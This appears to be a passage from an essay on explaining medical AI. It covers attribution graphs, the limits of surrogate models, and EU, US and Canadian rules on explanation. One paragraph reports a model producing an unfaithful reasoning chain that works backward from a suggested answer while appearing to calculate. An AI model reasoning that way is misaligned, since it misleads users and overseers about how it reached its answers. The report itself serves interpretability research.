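Mechanistic interpretability doesn't rely on the model's own account. One of its main tools is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a network gets from a particular prompt to a particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They proceeded like this:

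1. Train a readable replacement for part of the network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept, such as a symptom or a disease.
2. Run the prompt and record the error, meaning the difference between the substitute's values and the network's own. Adding the error back makes the replacement reproduce the original's output for this prompt. (The researchers copy the network's attention, which moves information between words, from the original without explaining it.)
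3. Trace how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and, in the end, the output.
4. Remove the weak links and group related features by hand, with labels based on the texts that activate them.
5. Intervene in the original model. Suppress a group of features there and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the main medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name one other symptom to ask about, and it answers "visual disturbances".

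The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but features for it were active inside the network. The pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for other signs of the disorder, including disturbed vision. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disease, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disease.

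A doctor could learn more from this graph than from a list of attributions. LIME might show that the pregnancy and the blood pressure mattered, but not that they affected the output through a suspected diagnosis of preeclampsia. It could produce the same list for a model that had only memorized a routine question for pregnant women with headaches. In this case, the model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so the graph supports the rationale's main step.

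The graphs can also expose unfaithful reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and told it the answer a person had got by hand. The model's written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph indicated that it had worked backward from the suggested answer to find an intermediate result that fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match.

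### The readable replacement is another approximation

The replacement in step 1 is also a surrogate. Researchers fit it to the network's internal activity and not just to its outputs, but the methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes it as trained to approximate parts of the model. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes on that paper, gives a rough idea of the gap, reporting that the largest replacement picked the same most likely next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. Adding back the error makes the outputs match for the prompt under study, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes. But they match by design, as SHAP's total matches the model's output, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Nobody can interpret the error, and it may contain an important part of the computation.

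Interventions supply the missing evidence. LIME also experiments on f by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, but it then fits a linear model to the results without testing it further. An attribution graph yields a prediction about the original model that a further experiment can refute, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the results. Researchers could also test a LIME explanation with more queries, but these would only show how the model's outputs change with its inputs. To find out whether the model's answer depends on an intermediate step such as "preeclampsia", they have to change that step inside the network.

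The evidence from Lindsey and colleagues has limits. They suppress a feature by forcing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce. In some experiments they needed very strong interventions to get an interesting effect, which they take to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A graph can also misrepresent a model's intermediate steps even when the replacement model's outputs match the original's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small artificial model that the replacement model can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of direct effects, partly because training rewards it for using few features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that something similar happens in real language models. A graph might link the patient's blood pressure directly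 to the question about her vision, even though preeclampsia was an intermediate step in the original model. So if a step is missing from the graph, a doctor shouldn't conclude that the model skipped it.

Researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, have since replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, but the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their best graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They chose textbook cases, but one was still unclear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain and wrote a justification that weighed heart failure against a heart attack. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had actually compared the two. They warn against treating the case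 study as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert.

### Simplified models and unfamiliar cases

A replacement that passes its tests on ordinary cases may still fail on unusual ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models trained only to close brackets correctly, so that "([" must continue with "])". The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers then simplified part of each network with methods common in interpretability research and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's.

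On sequences with familiar patterns, a version of the bracket-closing model reduced to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original still closed the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification instead did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models trained to complete code in one programming language and tested on others. These gaps tended to be larger where the model had to apply an exact rule than where several nearby clues pointed to the answer.

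*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that a simplified view of a model's internals can miss features the model has learned. In a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, a simplified view with two components kept the easy feature perfectly but lost the hard one, which reappeared only with at least four components.

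These simplifications are cruder than an attribution graph, but the risk is similar. A readable replacement might preserve the link from pregnancy and high blood pressure to preeclampsia, which medical texts describe thousands of times, but lose a rule that matters only when the patient also has long-standing kidney disease. The doctor of a patient with kidney disease would then have an explanation that is accurate for other women but not for her. Doctors can't build an attribution graph at the bedside, and one good graph from the developer wouldn't help much. It would be more useful to know that the developer had suppressed the preeclampsia features in several hundred varied cases, including patients with kidney disease, and how often the model's answer had changed as predicted.

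## What regulators and courts require an explanation to show

Few developers would test a model's internals on several hundred patients unless a law or a customer required it. Some laws that mention explanation or transparency require the actual grounds for an output, some require enough information to use the software safely, and others require evidence that it performs well. A surrogate model can't be relied on to give the actual grounds. It might help people use the software safely, but it isn't evidence that the software performs well.

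### The phone contract that CK was refused

An Austrian mobile operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

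The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This largely settles the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. (AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, had already seen opinion moving that way.)

The Court ruled that a company can't comply by just handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining, either. But the Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

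An explanation can therefore leave things out, but the words "actually applied" suggest that it can't misdescribe how the decision was made. The phrase refers to something close to what Babic and Cohen call a motivating reason. On this reading, an explanation that named creatinine when the black box had used lactate would fail, however well the surrogate behind it matched the black box's outputs. The case didn't involve a surrogate, so we don't know how a court would treat one.

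A SHAP list is a harder case. The judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the company used that data. A correct SHAP list might meet the judgment's narrower standard, but it doesn't show how a model uses the data, since the three invented models have identical lists and use blood pressure in very different ways. Telling the patient what her score would have been with a normal blood pressure would distinguish the models, provided the answer came from the black box rather than a surrogate.

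CK also needed some way to find out whether an explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the agency should disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. It held that a company claiming trade secrets, or protecting other people's data, must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This seems sensible for black boxes because, unlike CK, a court can appoint someone to rerun the model.

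### Why most patients fall outside the GDPR right

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A sepsis score that a doctor weighs against her own examination normally isn't such a decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A hospital might therefore owe its patients an explanation if its staff followed a score almost without thinking.

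The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on health data, generally requiring the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to keep a doctor in the decision, but doing so usually means the right to an explanation no longer applies. Whether the doctor's involvement protects the patient depends on how carefully the doctor checks the score, and the experiments on wrong outputs give reason to doubt that doctors check carefully enough.

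### What the AI Act requires of medical software

The EU's AI Act starts with the user of a system rather than the person affected by it. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, meaning those who use it professionally, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias.

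These articles mainly require information for safe use and some evidence of performance. Recital 72 in the Act's introduction, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes further and refers to deployers being able "to understand how the AI system works", but recitals aren't binding by themselves. A manufacturer could probably satisfy Article 13 without describing the actual reasons for each output, so the article neither clearly requires nor clearly forbids a surrogate. It would be hard to argue that a surrogate enabled appropriate use if it misled doctors about when to overrule the software.

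The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, links explainability techniques directly to these duties. That is reasonable if someone tests whether the technique helps. Otherwise, a manufacturer may add a list of attributions because it is the easiest way to look compliant.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it covers decisions based on the system's output even if they are not fully automated. But a hospital could explain that it used a score to rank patients, and how it combined the score with medical need, without explaining how the model calculated the score,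 so it may not need a surrogate.

The two groups of high-risk systems have different dates and different rights:

| Medical use | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Article 86 covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices containing AI that need an outside assessment, including much diagnostic software (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | No, unless Annex III also lists the use |
| Emergency triage of patients, and decisions by public authorities on eligibility for health services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

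A patient whom triage software put at the back of the queue would thus have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but a patient whose cancer scan was misread by a device would not. A public system that ranks patients like Tom for a kidney might also fall under Annex III, depending on whether a court treats a place in the queue as a decision about eligibility.

### The postponed duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

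The exemption for existing products may matter more than the delay. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. So a sepsis device that reached the European market in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without having to satisfy Article 13.

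According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a compliance company's copy of the amended timetable, the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* places the Article 86 right to an explanation in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A patient who invoked it today would probably face an argument over whether any system yet qualifies.

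The duties for medical devices may also be narrowed before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to them directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

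*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, objected to a similar change that members of the European Parliament proposed for the Omnibus. It warned that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk obligations. The proposal failed, and the industry association MedTech Europe now sees the revision of device law as the place to pursue the change. The warning is fair if nothing replaces Article 13, but under the Omnibus such product laws are expected to adopt corresponding requirements in due course. The Omnibus did move machinery, and it requires the Commission to write the corresponding requirements for machinery by August 2028.

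Companies and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus adds that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could meet this duty by having doctors predict a model's scores and see where they were wrong, but a short online course might also be enough.

### American software that a doctor can check

Under the U.S. 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians isn't a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. One condition, which an explanation can help meet, is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. A manufacturer can still sell software that fails this condition, but the software has to meet the rules for devices.

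The condition is easy to apply to software that recommends an antibiotic and cites a treatment guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline. It is much harder to apply to a random forest of 1,000 trees. If "basis" means the calculation, a surrogate model can't reliably show it. If it means the medical evidence for the recommendation, a doctor might be able to review that without knowing how the forest calculated its result, and a list of findings could help her.

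The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, along with a description of the data behind it, the validation results, and any missing or unexpected values for the patient. Most of this information concerns safe use and performance rather than the algorithm's logic, and a list of SHAP values alone would omit nearly all of it.

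Two limits keep many of the systems in this debate outside the exemption. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify, so adding a heatmap to an X-ray model doesn't exempt it. Software also doesn't qualify if clinicians have to act on its recommendation at once, as with a stroke or sepsis alarm, because the FDA doesn't expect them to review the basis for the recommendation independently. This second limit seems right, since an explanation isn't a safeguard if clinicians have no time to check it.

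In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for software that does count as a device. The regulators recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The qualifier "when available" allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe. The principles aren't binding, and good information about performance still depends on good trials, which many cleared devices lacked.

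### The Canadian bill

Canada came close to a stricter rule in Bill C-27, which would have required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". The words "led to" refer to the actual grounds, as the European judgment does. As Babic and Cohen quote the bill, it covered predictions and recommendations that could significantly affect someone as well as decisions, so it was not limited to fully automated decisions.

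A surrogate that only matched the outputs, like ProPublica's model of the COMPAS scores, would probably not have met the Canadian bill's requirement. Canadian courts never had to interpret the phrase, because the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The bill would mainly have governed private companies, so many public hospitals would probably have fallen outside it.

### Whether there should be a right to an explanation

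Babic, Gerke and colleagues opposed making explainability a condition of selling a medical device. None of the European or American rules quite does this. Article 13 is a condition of sale, but a manufacturer may be able to meet it with clear instructions and accurate performance figures. Their objection would apply if regulators or standards bodies started to treat an attribution method as proof of transparency.

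A right to an explanation differs from the condition of sale because it belongs to one person and arises after a decision, so someone could consistently support the right and oppose the condition. The Court of Justice's main reason for the right is that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. CK's case supports this, because her request revealed a conflict between what the agency had told her and the rating used against her. A figure for the average accuracy of the agency's scores would not have revealed that conflict.

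Babic and Cohen argue that the law should require explainability only if the explanations guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgments such as blame. They think post-hoc methods often fail to do this. Their argument is a strong one against accepting a surrogate as compliance, but it doesn't count against requiring the actual reasons where someone can supply them. Babic and Cohen cite a 1943 US Supreme Court case under which courts may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. A good reason found afterward isn't enough under that rule, which makes it harder to defend the proposal to replace explanation with justification, at least when a public body makes the decision.

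Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to MINT's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. The feasibility objection is weaker if the Court's suggestion is good law, because anyone who can rerun a model can find out how different data would have changed the result. The objection that the right is poorly targeted is harder to answer in medicine.

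Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients might reasonably ask. These include how good the AI is, whether it is racially biased, who developed it, and why the doctor did or didn't follow its advice. A list of influential inputs answers none of them. Patients may also want to know why they have one disease and not another, and a doctor can answer by comparing the alternatives, which most models don't explicitly do. And whatever the method produces, the doctor will usually simplify it again for the patient. (Ploug and Holm say that most current methods explain a system in general and not the individual case. That isn't true of LIME or SHAP, but their argument doesn't depend on it.)

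They also think some requests for an explanation are really challenges. A patient who says her neighbor had the same symptoms but got a different diagnosis may want somebody to reconsider hers. A second doctor could do that without knowing anything about the model, while even a perfectly faithful explanation might not get her diagnosis reconsidered. This is a reason not to make explanation the only remedy. But a patient who suspects the software used a wrong blood pressure needs to know whether that affected the result, and here the right to an explanation supports the right to contest the decision.

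None of these rules entitles a doctor to an explanation. The GDPR and Article 86 protect the person affected, and Article 13 provides information to the deployer, normally the hospital. The American condition concerns what the clinician can review, but it only determines whether the software is exempt from the device rules. Whether a doctor can change one value and see the new score usually depends on what the hospital asked for when it bought the software.
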